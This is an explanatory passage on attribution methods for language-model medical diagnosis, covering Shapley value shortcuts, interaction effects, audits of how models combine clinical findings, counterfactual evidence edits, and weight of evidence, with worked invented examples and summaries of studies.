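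KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by regression. It assumes that the margin is the baseline plus one score for each finding shown, then finds the scores that best fit the sampled subsets. As *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* explains, the regression gives the most weight to very small and very large subsets, where the effect of a single finding is easiest to see. With eight findings, a subset of one or seven has 20 times the weight of a subset of four. If the regression includes every subset, the scores are exactly the Shapley values.

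### What the shortcuts give up

These calculations assume that the same prompt always gives the same number. This is nearly true when the number is an option letter's log-probability, but not when it comes from a randomly sampled reply. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, worked out which Shapley properties still hold under this randomness and which still hold under various shortcuts.

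The scores no longer satisfy efficiency if the explainer queries the model again each time a subset comes up and the model returns a different margin. In the invented case, the margin for A and B enters the scores of all three findings. Suppose this margin is 2.4 when the explainer computes the scores for A and B, but 2.7 when it computes the score for C. The score for C then falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and the total falls from 4.0 to 3.9.

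Storing and reusing the first result for each subset restores efficiency and saves many calls. But each stored result then relies on one random reply, and Naudot and colleagues warn that users may think the model is less random than it is. Averaging several replies per subset reduces the noise, and storing the averages keeps efficiency.

llmSHAP can save more calls by sliding a window along the list of findings. It computes Shapley values for the findings inside the window, keeping all the others in the prompt, and then averages each finding's scores over the windows that contain it. A window of one finding is the same as leave-one-out, and a window as long as the list gives the full Shapley calculation.

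| Method | Model calls for 10 findings | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every subset, new reply each time | 10,240 | no | yes | yes |
| Every subset, stored replies | 1,024 | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window of 3 | up to 64 | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | no | yes | yes |

The "yes" for the first method is conditional. The method gives two findings equal scores if their measured effects are equal, but random variation in the replies means the effects will seldom be equal.

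Without symmetry, the order of the list affects the scores. With a window of two and the order A, B, C, the scores in the invented case are 1.4 for the pain, 2.7 for the leg and 0.4 for the absence of fever. If the prompt lists the leg last, the same margins give 1.9, 3.0 and 0.35. The pain's score rises by 0.5 because its only window now always includes the swollen leg.

Naudot and colleagues tried the methods on GPT-4.1 mini, asking it which disease best fits a list of symptoms. They scored each subset by how similar its reply was to the reply for the full list. The version with stored replies agreed most consistently with the full calculation without them. Agreement fluctuated for leave-one-out, and a window of three fell in between. The full calculation without stored replies was noisy because it used new random replies. Naudot and colleagues present the medical task only as an illustration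 and do not claim that the results support using language models for it.

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) also compares replies, but it samples the subsets. The sample always includes the prompts with one unit removed, plus a random selection of others. A unit's score is the average similarity for prompts that include it minus the average for prompts that don't. The method then rescales the scores.

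This difference of averages is not always a Shapley value. In the invented case, using only the three leave-one-out prompts, it gives 0.3 for the pain, 1.8 for the leg and −2.1 for the absence of fever. The ranking is right, but the last score should be positive, because the absence of fever raises the margin in every context. It comes out negative because each prompt that includes the absence of fever lacks one of the two stronger findings. With all eight prompts, the method gives the correct values here, but only because no effect depends on all three findings at once. If three findings raised the margin by 1 only when all were present, it would give each 0.25, for a total of 0.75 rather than 1.

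Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether the real words scored higher than the inserted ones. The average gap between the two was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when they asked Llama 3 for importance scores, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should give a gap near 0, so the test was noisy and TokenSHAP's advantage is modest. They also acknowledge that TokenSHAP's scores vary somewhat from run to run.

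The way TokenSHAP compares replies causes another problem for diagnosis. It measures similarity by shared words, giving rare words more weight, so it scores "pulmonary embolism" and "a clot in the lung" as different, but "embolism is likely" and "embolism is unlikely" as very similar. Replies also tend to repeat the findings, so removing a finding from the prompt can change the reply's wording without changing the diagnosis.

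### Comparing three explainers on one classifier

Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, compared SHAP, integrated gradients and importance scores written by GPT-4o as explanations of a BioLinkBERT classifier trained to judge whether a medical study is methodologically rigorous. The classifier was 87.9% accurate on its validation set and 70.5% accurate on the 200 studies used for the comparison. The researchers chose those studies to be spread evenly over the classifier's predicted probabilities, so they included many difficult cases.

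Every explainer scored all 80,901 tokens in the studies. The version of SHAP was the partition explainer, which hides groups of neighboring tokens together and needed only 86 altered inputs for a text of 512 tokens. Integrated gradients used 30 steps from a baseline of padding.

GPT-4o could run its own experiments on the classifier. It first masked each token separately, then chose 10 to 30 combinations to mask in each of ten rounds, and saw the classifier's output every time. It then wrote an importance score for each token. In one version of the prompt, GPT-4o saw only the positions of the tokens, while in the other it also saw the tokens and the criteria for judging rigor.

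To test the scores, Zhou and colleagues masked the tokens in order of importance and averaged the change in the predicted probability of "rigorous". Masking tokens with positive scores should lower this probability, and masking those with negative scores should raise it. A change in the expected direction counts as positive in this table.

| Explainer | All tokens | Tokens with positive scores | Tokens with negative scores |
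|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 | 0.045 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, with tokens | 0.029 | 0.049 | −0.021 |

SHAP and integrated gradients performed about equally well overall. Integrated gradients did better on positive tokens, perhaps partly because of its baseline, which the classifier gave only an 11.7% probability of being rigorous. Zhou and colleagues note that such a low starting point may inflate the scores of words that favor rigor.

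GPT-4o did far worse, and masking the tokens that it scored as negative moved the probability the wrong way. Reversing the signs of all its scores made the overall results even worse, so swapped signs don't explain the failure. GPT-4o already had the effect of masking each token, and copying those results would have given leave-one-out scores, so it failed at turning the results into scores. The method was also the slowest and cost about $1 per study. The test used a November 2024 version of the model and only two prompts, so the result may not apply to newer models.

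The correlation between SHAP and integrated gradients was 0.367, so a straight-line fit from one set of scores explains only about 13% of the variation in the other. GPT-4o's scores had almost no correlation with those from either method, at most 0.032 in absolute value. Results were similar for the 141 studies the classifier labeled correctly.

A low correlation does not show that either method is wrong. In the example with two overlapping signs in the leg, the leave-one-out scores (0, 0 and 0.5) and the Shapley values (1, 1 and 0.5) have a correlation of −1, yet both are correct because they measure different things. SHAP and integrated gradients also measure different things, since SHAP hides groups of tokens and integrated gradients follows gradients from a baseline. The main evidence against GPT-4o's scores is the masking test. The correlation of only 0.083 between its two versions is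 further evidence, because both almost always defined importance as the change in predicted probability.

The disagreement does show that a single token's score depends heavily on the method, so a reader needs to know how the explainer computed a score for "randomized" before comparing it with another. Agreement is limited evidence too, because two methods can share a fault. SHAP and integrated gradients both gave high importance to words such as "randomized", "blind" and "cohort", which fits the criteria for rigor and makes both explanations plausible. The masking test is better evidence of faithfulness, although it checks only the ranking of the tokens and has the usual problem that masked text is unnatural input for the model.

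### Turning SHAP values into prose

In many clinical systems, a separate risk model makes the prediction from measurements and codes, SHAP explains the prediction, and a language model only turns the SHAP values into prose. The explanation is faithful only if the SHAP values describe the risk model correctly and the text describes the SHAP values correctly.

For example, *NEURON* (2026), by Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, explains predictions of death in hospital for intensive care patients with acute heart failure. Its risk models use 18 clinical features, such as age, urine output and heart rate, along with features from a medical terminology. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model then writes a narrative from the SHAP values, the patient's notes and a set of clinical facts.

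Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared these narratives with a plain text version of the SHAP values. Another language model, rather than clinicians, scored both from 0 to 1 over 30 runs.

| Score from the judging model | SHAP values as text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |
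| Overall (average) | 0.558 | 0.807 |

The judge rated the narratives much easier to use and more convincing, but hardly more faithful. The faithfulness score rose by 0.008, which is less than 1% of the overall gain and far smaller than the variation between runs. The judge also based that score only on reading the text, without testing the risk model.

The risk model never received the patient's notes, so a sentence based on them can't explain what moved the prediction, even if the notes support it. The narratives also contained invented information despite strict instructions. When the researchers tried a smaller model, it sometimes wrote that patients were receiving dobutamine and dopamine when they were not.

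Other systems have had fewer errors. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to explain a model that predicts whether a mental health patient will return to the emergency department within 30 days. A medical student and a graduate student checked 100 of the system's narratives against the patient records and the SHAP values. They found one error, a 92 that should have been 93. The study did not test whether the narratives affected clinicians' decisions.

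A narrative that matches the SHAP values can still mislead. In the emergency department data, exercise was "unclear" for 60% of visits. Ahmed and colleagues caution that a high SHAP value for this category probably reflects missing documentation, not the patient's habits. Some of the inputs also came from a language model that sorted free text into categories, and it classified home environment correctly only 63% of the time. SHAP can show how a category affected the risk model's prediction, but not why the language model chose that category.

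*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) tested the attribution and the text separately. The risk model predicted whether people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. For 307 people with complete data, Kamalov hid up to four items: the brain MRI, the amyloid scan, the spinal fluid results and the genotype. Kamalov could then restore an item's true value and measure how much it changed the prediction.

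Across five ways of handling missing data, 12% to 23% of the total attribution went to missing tests. When all four tests were missing, the share was 28% to 45%. This happens because the model still receives a substitute for each missing test, such as an average value, and SHAP treats the substitute like any other input. The result also depends on the reference value, which serves as the baseline. If the reference for a missing test is the same average, the test's score is exactly 0. When Kamalov instead used a sample of other patients as the reference, 17.8% of the attribution from the same risk model went to missing tests.

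Four language models then wrote a total of 51,200 reports. When they had to fill in a fixed template, their statements about the direction of an effect agreed with the attributions 74% of the time for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, 92% for one with 14 billion and 100% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A capable language model can therefore report SHAP values almost perfectly, including values that credit a scan nobody performed.

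Advice about missing tests was less reliable. When the prompt named the missing tests but gave no template, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right only 6% of the time about whether getting a test would change the prediction by at least 10 percentage points. The template raised this to 82%. Accuracy reached 99.9% when a program checked each claim against the risk model's prediction with the test restored and sent any errors back for correction. This check needs the test's result, so a clinic can't run it for a test the patient has never had.

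## Testing how findings act in combination

A Shapley value gives each finding a single number, which can be misleading in diagnosis. A finding may matter only when another finding is present, or it may support one disease while counting against another.

Removing one finding at a time does not solve the first problem. *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026) includes a small demonstration with four case descriptions that its author wrote. Removing the most distinctive clause from the psoriasis description lowered the model's probability for psoriasis from above 99.99% to 0.12%. In the descriptions of asthma and malaria, no single removal changed the probability by more than 0.02 percentage points, probably because the remaining clauses were always enough for the model to identify the disease.

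The value of evidence also depends on the diagnosis. *EarlyDx* (2026) removed one type of evidence at a time from 2,000 emergency department cases. Without radiology, the model's F1 score fell by 0.37 for fractures and 0.22 for pneumonia. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, only removing the ECG reduced performance.

### Calculating an interaction

An interaction effect is the part of a change in the margin that belongs to a group of findings together, beyond the effects of its members and of any smaller groups among them:

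I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T)

As in the Shapley formula, v is the margin. The sum runs over every subset T of the group S, including the empty one. In the invented case, with chest pain (A), a swollen leg (B) and no fever (C), the formula gives these results:

| Findings | Calculation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 + 1.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 + 1.2 | 1.8 |
| C | −1.0 + 1.2 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 2.4 + 0.6 − 0.6 − 1.2 | 1.2 |
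| A and C | −0.2 + 0.6 + 1.0 − 1.2 | 0.2 |
| B and C | 0.8 − 0.6 + 1.0 − 1.2 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 2.8 − 2.4 + 0.2 − 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 + 1.2 | 0 |

The seven interactions add up to 4.0, the full rise in the margin. Game theorists call each interaction a Harsanyi dividend, as *INTER* (2025) explains. The Shapley value splits each one equally among the findings in it.

*Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (2026) interprets a positive interaction between two findings as synergy, a negative one as redundancy, and one near zero as a sign that the findings act independently. For the prompt that listed both "swelling of one leg" and "left calf larger than right", the interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, because the second sign adds nothing to the first.

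With more than two candidates, an interaction can also come from the way the margin is defined. Suppose embolism, pneumonia and heart failure start with equal scores. One finding raises the score for pneumonia by 2, and another raises the score for heart failure by 2. The margin for embolism is −2 with either finding alone and still −2 with both, because only the strongest competitor counts. The interaction is −2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 2 in favor of embolism, although neither finding supports embolism and neither changes the other's effect on the scores. Measuring the margin against one fixed competitor avoids this.

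### How the July 2026 audit worked

Liao and colleagues used interactions to check whether five open-weight models combine evidence in ways that make clinical sense. They first split each case into units of evidence. For their main dataset, DDXPlus, which consists of synthetic patients with structured findings, they selected eight findings per case. They mixed findings that supported the correct diagnosis with findings that supported competing diagnoses, stated absences and nonspecific findings. For CupCase and MedCase, which draw on case reports, they extracted six short statements per case.

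They then calculated each model's margin for every subset of the units. With all the evidence present, the models chose the correct diagnosis in these percentages of cases:

| Model | DDXPlus (500 cases) | CupCase (200) | MedCase (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.8 | 87.0 | 40.5 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 74.0 | 87.5 | 55.0 |
| MedGemma-4B | 64.0 | 70.5 | 43.5 |
| BioMistral-7B | 54.6 | 80.0 | 44.5 |
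| Llama3-Med42-8B | 73.4 | 77.0 | 49.0 |

On DDXPlus, every prompt included the patient's other findings, so even the baseline prompt described the patient in some detail. If one of those findings repeats a selected one, the selected finding may appear to have no effect.

Next, Liao and colleagues calculated the interactions of one, two and three findings, and kept those of at least 0.5 in either direction. In the invented case, they would keep the chest pain, the swollen leg and their joint effect.

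To interpret an interaction, they gave each finding a role relative to the diagnosis being considered. A finding can support that diagnosis, support a competing one, count against the diagnosis or report an absence, describe background risk, or be probably irrelevant. A rash supports lupus but has no bearing on an inguinal hernia, a bulge of tissue in the groin. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) describes a similar audit of a legal language model, in which the researchers could declare that some phrases, such as those about another person's actions, should not affect the judgment. In medicine, however, a finding's role usually depends on which diagnosis is being considered.

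Fixed rules then labeled each interaction. The first rule flags a positive interaction that contains an absent or excluding finding, and the second flags findings with no clinical link to the diagnosis. The rules label most other interactions as support, redundancy, background risk or conflict between diagnoses. In the invented case, the chest pain and the absence of fever have a positive interaction of 0.2, which is too weak to keep. The first rule would flag a stronger one, even though the absence of fever reasonably counts against pneumonia. The rules also flag positive interactions made up only of evidence for competitors. Some DDXPlus cases have 20 candidates, so a change in which competitor is strongest could produce some of these flags.

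By these rules, most interactions made sense. Conflict between diagnoses accounted for 46% to 52% of the total strength (the sum of the interactions, ignoring their signs) on the three datasets, and plausible support accounted for another 42% to 54%. Evidence for pneumonia should lower the margin for asthma, so a large negative interaction is not an error in itself. Possible misuse of negated findings accounted for 1.2% to 3.0% of the total strength on DDXPlus, depending on the model.

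Liao and colleagues argue that accuracy does not show how a model uses evidence, since the most accurate models did not have the largest share of plausible support. But the share of possible negation misuse tended to fall as accuracy rose. It was lowest for OpenBioLLM, the most accurate model on DDXPlus, and highest for BioMistral, the least accurate. Five models are too few to settle whether accuracy reflects how a model uses evidence.

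### What the reviewers judged invalid

Five medical reviewers with PhDs independently judged 130 strong interactions from DDXPlus. They did not know which model each one came from or how the rules had labeled it. All five agreed on 77% of the items, and adjudication settled the rest.

| Label from the rules | Valid | Questionable | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the diagnosis | 29 | 1 | 0 |
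| Conflict between diagnoses | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| Background or history | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Misuse of a negated finding | 9 | 0 | 11 |
| Control or unclear | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **111** | **8** | **11** |

All 11 invalid interactions were among the 20 flagged for negated findings. In some, "no recent travel" increased the support for allergic sinusitis, an asthma attack or the nerve disorder Guillain-Barré syndrome. In others, entries about a rash or the absence of peeling skin supported an inguinal hernia or influenza. The reviewers accepted the other nine, so 45% of these flags were false alarms.

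The sample deliberately included many flagged interactions, so 11 in 130 is not an error rate. The rules may also miss errors. A separate check of 100 strong interactions that the rules had not singled out found that 10% were invalid, although the main review had found no invalid ones among its 110 items with other labels.

Liao and colleagues drew all 11 invalid interactions from the output of the audit that scored groups of up to three findings. Scoring findings one at a time would have found none of them, and scoring pairs would have found four. This is good evidence that single scores miss such errors, but it can't show that groups of three are enough, because all 11 came from that audit.

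Liao and colleagues also tested whether flags remained after changes to the wording of the prompt, the order of the candidates and the method of hiding findings. Of 300 flagged interactions, 120 passed all three checks. Applying the checks raised the proportion confirmed as invalid from 55% to 80%, but reduced the number of confirmed cases from about 165 to 96. The checks are useful for compiling a short list of reliable examples, but finding every possible fault also requires reading the flags they discard.

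### Removing the suspicious findings

An interaction is only part of a finding's effect, so Liao and colleagues also removed some suspicious findings and scored the cases again. One was a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, in a patient who had the disease. The history is relevant, but it also puts the exact name of the correct answer in the prompt. Removing it lowered Qwen's margin by 9.50, which divides the ratio of the two probabilities by about 13,000, but did not change the answer. In BioMistral's example, the removal lowered the margin by 6.13 and changed the answer.

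In the hernia example, removing the skin findings raised the margin by 2.25 and left the ranking unchanged. The skin findings interacted positively with abdominal pain, but overall they made hernia less likely, probably by supporting skin diseases or allergies. It would therefore be wrong to explain the answer by saying that the model treated the rash as a sign of hernia. For lupus, removing the skin findings lowered the margin by 7.50, which makes clinical sense.

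A larger test, on 86 patients and all five models, measured how often an edit strongly changed the score, margin or rank of a diagnosis that the model had first got right. Editing the skin findings did so in 29.3% of the hernia cases with strong skin interactions and 27.8% of the comparison cases with weak ones, though the comparison cases came from only five patients. For "no recent travel", the rates were 11.6% with strong interactions and 5.6% with weak ones. A strong interaction is therefore a reason to test a finding, but not a reliable sign that the answer depends on it.

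### Limits of the audit

The audit covers only small models and scores only option letters, so the results may not apply to larger models or to models that reason in writing before they answer.

The number of subsets to test also limits the method. Measuring interactions of up to three findings takes 93 subsets for eight findings but 4,526 for 30. *ProxySPEX* (2025) describes a way to find the important interactions with about a tenth of the model calls that an earlier method needed. This approach relies on large interactions building on smaller ones, so it may miss findings that matter only as a complete group.

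Negated findings need more than one kind of edit, because hiding a finding is different from denying it. In their larger test, Liao and colleagues removed "no recent travel", marked it as unspecified, and changed it to "recent travel". Hiding the entry alone doesn't show whether the model responds to the denial or to the mere mention of travel.

A system can also turn a negated finding into a positive one before scoring any diagnosis. *NSIDDx* (2026) reports 26 cases in which a diagnostic pipeline matched a denied symptom to a standard term for a condition the patient did not have. For instance, "denied: hemoptysis" (not coughing up blood) became "hemoptysis" and counted as positive evidence. Checking the data that reaches the scoring step can rule out this fault.

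### Changing the decisive evidence

Hiding findings tests how a model performs with less information, but it doesn't change the patient's diagnosis. A stricter test replaces the findings that distinguish two diseases, so the correct answer changes too. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made 5,383 pairs of original and altered cases this way from DDXPlus. Physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and found that 96.1% met the quality criteria.

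GPT-5 solved 54.3% of the original cases. When the decisive findings in those cases changed, it kept the old diagnosis 51.9% of the time, switched to the correct new one 29% of the time, and otherwise gave another wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the old diagnosis 60.9% of the time. Both models date from 2025. The cases were difficult because Chen and colleagues had selected ones in which the two diseases were almost equally probable. The test shows that a model underused the new evidence, but it doesn't show which of the remaining findings led the model to keep the old diagnosis.

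Some systems edit evidence to improve a diagnosis. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), several model agents change a case's findings and compare the resulting probabilities. On hospital records, inserting a new finding had the largest effect, a median shift of 0.163. In another test, removing the editing step lowered accuracy from 43.3% to 23.3%, but the test had only 30 cases, so the difference is six patients.

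In *CDEG*, Dai, Meng and colleagues (2026) used edits to decide which evidence to learn from. They ran models several times on the same case and paired each failed run with a similar successful one. They then added findings the failed run had missed, or drew attention to findings it already contained. They counted a finding as decisive only if GPT-5.5 then switched to the successful run's diagnosis, regardless of which diagnosis came first in the prompt. They also kept evidence against such a switch.

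Guidance based on these findings raised the accuracy of four models by an average of 7.63 percentage points on hospital cases and 8.88 on simulated consultations. For Gemini 3 Flash on the hospital cases, accuracy was 53.0% with the guidance, 43.5% when Dai and colleagues skipped the GPT-5.5 check, and 41.5% with no guidance. The check clearly helped, but it identified evidence that influenced GPT-5.5, which may differ from the evidence that influenced the model that made the diagnosis.

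### Which evidence models seek

Dai and colleagues also examined the 117 cases that Gemini 3 Flash got wrong without guidance. In 59, the model had not obtained the decisive evidence. In 44, it had the evidence but did not use it properly, and in the other 14, the evidence conflicted. An attribution can help with the 44, but it can't give a score to a test that the model never requested.

Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, measured how much such omissions matter, using 181 cases that the model could solve with all the evidence. When the model had to request evidence itself, it was right in 33.1% of cases after three requests. When it could first read the whole case, without the diagnosis, and pick the three most useful facts, those facts led to the right answer in 73.5%. Many requests produced nothing new, but this explains only part of the gap, since accuracy was still 63.0%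 when the picked facts were limited to the number the requests had produced.

Ling then added missed facts to cases the model had got wrong. In the 33 cases that allowed every comparison, adding the fact the model had ranked first corrected the diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than adding a control fact from the same case. The advantage was 24.8 points for the second-ranked fact and 10.3 for the third. On average, the model's ranking therefore agreed with the facts' effects on its answers. The model is identified as GPT-5.5 in Ling's main text but as DeepSeek V3.2 in the appendix.

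Models may also answer too early. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that more than 55% of answers came within the first two rounds of evidence, and that laboratory results prompted early answers even when models were told to wait. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the findings from 1,050 published cases, one finding at a time. When they blocked answers until the evidence was sufficient, accuracy in the affected cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. They also tested a weaker and a stronger version of misleading evidence. The stronger version lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than the weaker one.

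Feng and colleagues also reordered the early findings, and 29.0% to 52.9% of the outcomes changed. This matters for interactions because the formula assumes that the margin depends only on which findings are present. When a model reached the point of sufficient evidence in both orders, its probabilities for the candidates were similar across the two. The order therefore seems to affect when a model commits to an answer more than how it weighs a complete set of findings.

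More evidence can make a model more likely to answer without making it more accurate. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three models diagnose, request one more finding or refer the case to a clinician. Given identical evidence, the models chose different actions in 137 of 200 situations. Qwen 3.8 27B made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after receiving a finding it chose, compared with 57.1% after a random finding. This difference was statistically uncertain, and the effect on correctness was even less clear.

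*DiagTrace* (2026) separates the search for evidence from the diagnosis by giving the model the correct diagnosis at the start. The model must then request the evidence that led to it, and the benchmark measures what it requests, in what order and at what cost. Models differed substantially, so having the diagnosis did not ensure that a model could find the evidence for it.

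## Weighing the evidence for and against each diagnosis

Attributions and interactions describe how a model responds to findings. A clinician may also want to know how strongly a finding favors one disease over another. "Evidence-weighted explanation" refers to a family of methods that score each finding by this strength. The methods differ in how they get the scores, and some of the scores don't influence the model's answer.

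### Weight of evidence

The statistician I. J. Good popularized the standard definition from 1950 onwards, building on an idea of Charles Sanders Peirce from 1878. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapted it to explain machine-learning models. For a finding e and two competing diagnoses, h and h′:

weight of evidence = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | h′) ]

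The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how common the finding is among patients with h divided by how common it is among patients with h′. Here h′ can also mean the absence of h. If fever is twice as common in people with flu as in people without it, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the weight is ln 2, or about 0.69. A positive weight favors h, a negative weight favors h′, and a weight of zero favors neither.

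By Bayes' rule, the weight adds to the log-odds that the patient had before the finding:

log-odds after the finding = log-odds before it + weight of evidence

Weighing the evidence in this way keeps the base rate of the disease separate from the evidence in the case. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) recommends displaying the two separately, because people reason poorly about a single probability that combines them. In the paper's example, a classifier labels a breast tumor malignant because the concavity and compactness of the cells weigh strongly in favor of malignancy, while the starting log-odds and the cells' radius and area weigh slightly against it. This classifier calculates its answer from the weights, so the explanation is faithful by construction.

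For most models, a weight of evidence differs from an attribution, which measures how far a finding moved the model's output. If leg swelling has a weight of 1.8 in favor of embolism in patient data, but adding it raises a model's margin by only 0.2, the weight is accurate for the disease but overstates how much the finding affected the model. However, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that weights of evidence are equivalent to SHAP scores for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up its inputs.

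### Why overlapping findings break simple addition

Of 1,000 invented patients, 100 have a pulmonary embolism, so the prior probability is 10%. The table gives counts for two signs in the leg.

| Sign | With embolism | Without embolism | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swelling of one leg | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 6 |
| Tender calf | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 3 |
| Tender calf, among patients with swelling | 48 of 60 | 60 of 90 | 1.2 |

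A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 6 for the swelling gives odds of 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%. Multiplying by 3 for the tenderness gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. The same calculation in natural logarithms is −2.20 + 1.79 + 1.10 = 0.69.

The 67% is wrong for these patients. Once the swelling is known, tenderness has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, so the odds of an embolism are 0.8 to 1 and the probability is 44%. This matches the counts, since 48 of the 108 patients with both signs have an embolism.

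Simple addition assumes that, within each group, tenderness is equally common in patients with and without swelling. On that assumption, 36 patients with an embolism and 18 without one would have both signs. The true numbers are 48 and 60. An injured calf is often both swollen and tender, so many patients without a clot have both signs, and the second sign adds little evidence to the first. Classifiers that ignore such overlap make the naive Bayes assumption.

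Adding the weights still works if each one takes the earlier findings into account, but the weights then depend on the order of the findings. The ratios are 6 for the swelling and 1.2 for the tenderness if the swelling comes first, and 2.4 and 3 if the tenderness does. Both pairs multiply to 7.2, so the order changes the credit for each sign but not the probability of the diagnosis. An explainer can average each sign's weight over the two orders, as the Shapley value does, or treat the signs as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 7.2. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues recommend grouping related symptoms when a case has many findings.

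They also explain a choice among many diagnoses in steps. The first step might weigh viral against bacterial diseases, and the next flu against other viral diseases. At each step, the explainer can hide weights below a threshold. Good suggested a threshold of 2, which in natural logarithms is a likelihood ratio of about 7.4 and would hide the swelling in the example.

Readers can misuse a base rate even when they see it separately. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested their tool with ten machine-learning practitioners. In the tutorial, seven struggled with prior probabilities, and most of the ten ignored the priors or used them incorrectly, although they later answered questions correctly with the tool. Some also mistook a negative weight for a negative input value, and two gave wrong answers as a result.

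### Where the weights come from

| Source of the weight | What it describes | Role in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Published diagnostic studies | the patients in those studies | drives the answer only if a program calculates the diagnosis from the weights |
| A model that scores each finding separately | that model's own calculation | drives the answer |
| A language model's probabilities | how the model's preference changes | measured after the answer |
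| Numbers that a language model states | possibly neither the disease nor the model | usually attached to the answer |

Diagnostic studies usually report sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease who have the finding, and specificity, the share of patients without the disease who lack it. When a finding is present, its likelihood ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which for the swelling is 0.6/0.1 = 6. When a finding is absent, the ratio is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, here 0.4/0.9 = 0.44, so the absence of swelling has a weight of −0.81. Studies that report each finding separately don't show how much the findings overlap.

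Evidence is easier to collect from counts in text. *Counting Clues* (2025) describes a ranker that scores diagnoses by how often they appear alongside a case's clinical concepts in two large collections of text used to train language models. The counts determine the ranker's answer and anyone can inspect them, but they measure what people write about, which may differ from what patients have.

To get weights that describe an existing model, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues fit a second model that estimates how common each finding is among the cases to which the first model assigns each diagnosis. If a developer used the true diagnoses, the weights would describe the disease instead. Even weights based on the predictions are only as faithful as the second model's estimates. The researchers tested those estimates on a classifier that made the same naive Bayes assumption as the second model, so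 the test could not reveal errors from that assumption.

### A model that scores each piece of evidence

McInerney, Dickinson and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, built a system in which the weights do drive the answer. It estimates the risk of cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) from the earlier notes of intensive care patients. For each note, the system asks a language model, Flan-T5, whether there is evidence about a condition or risk factor. If the reply is yes, Flan-T5 writes a short snippet describing it. A smaller model, ClinicalBERT, then converts each snippet into a score for each diagnosis:

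log-odds of the diagnosis = log-odds from its prevalence + average snippet score

Additive models normally add the scores, but McInerney and colleagues found that averaging worked better because the number of snippets varies. With averaging, a snippet's effect on the risk depends on the other snippets' scores. With a prior of 10%, a single snippet with a score of 1.79 gives a risk of 40%. Adding a second snippet with a score of 1.10 lowers the average to 1.45 and the risk to 32%, although both snippets favor the diagnosis. The system shows the risk that each snippet would give alone, so a clinician could see two snippets that each raise the risk and not realize that the second one lowered the combined risk.

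The model also has no interactions, so a snippet gets the same score whatever else is in the record. This additive model predicted about as well as less transparent models with the same input, but replacing the full notes with snippets reduced accuracy somewhat.

Four clinicians reviewed 24 cases. They rated 38% of the snippets useful or very useful when the system ranked them by the size of their scores, compared with 24% when it ranked them by Flan-T5's confidence. When the system ranked raw sentences from the notes by score, they rated 26% useful or very useful. The magnitudes of the snippets' effects seemed inflated, possibly because the scores of strong snippets must be large to offset the many uninformative ones in the average, so the researchers told the clinicians to focus on the direction of each effect.

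Five snippets were partly or wholly invented, and the clinicians had rated three of them as useful. Such snippets have faithful scores but are not grounded.

### Weights from a language model's probabilities

The diagnostic margin is a difference in log-probabilities, so a change in it has the same units as a weight of evidence. In the invented case of the breathless patient, showing the swollen leg alone raised the margin by 1.8, as if the sign were six times as common in embolism as in pneumonia. When the prompt already included the chest pain, the swollen leg raised the margin by 3.0, which implies a ratio of 20. These ratios describe the model's behavior and may be far from the true ratios in patients.

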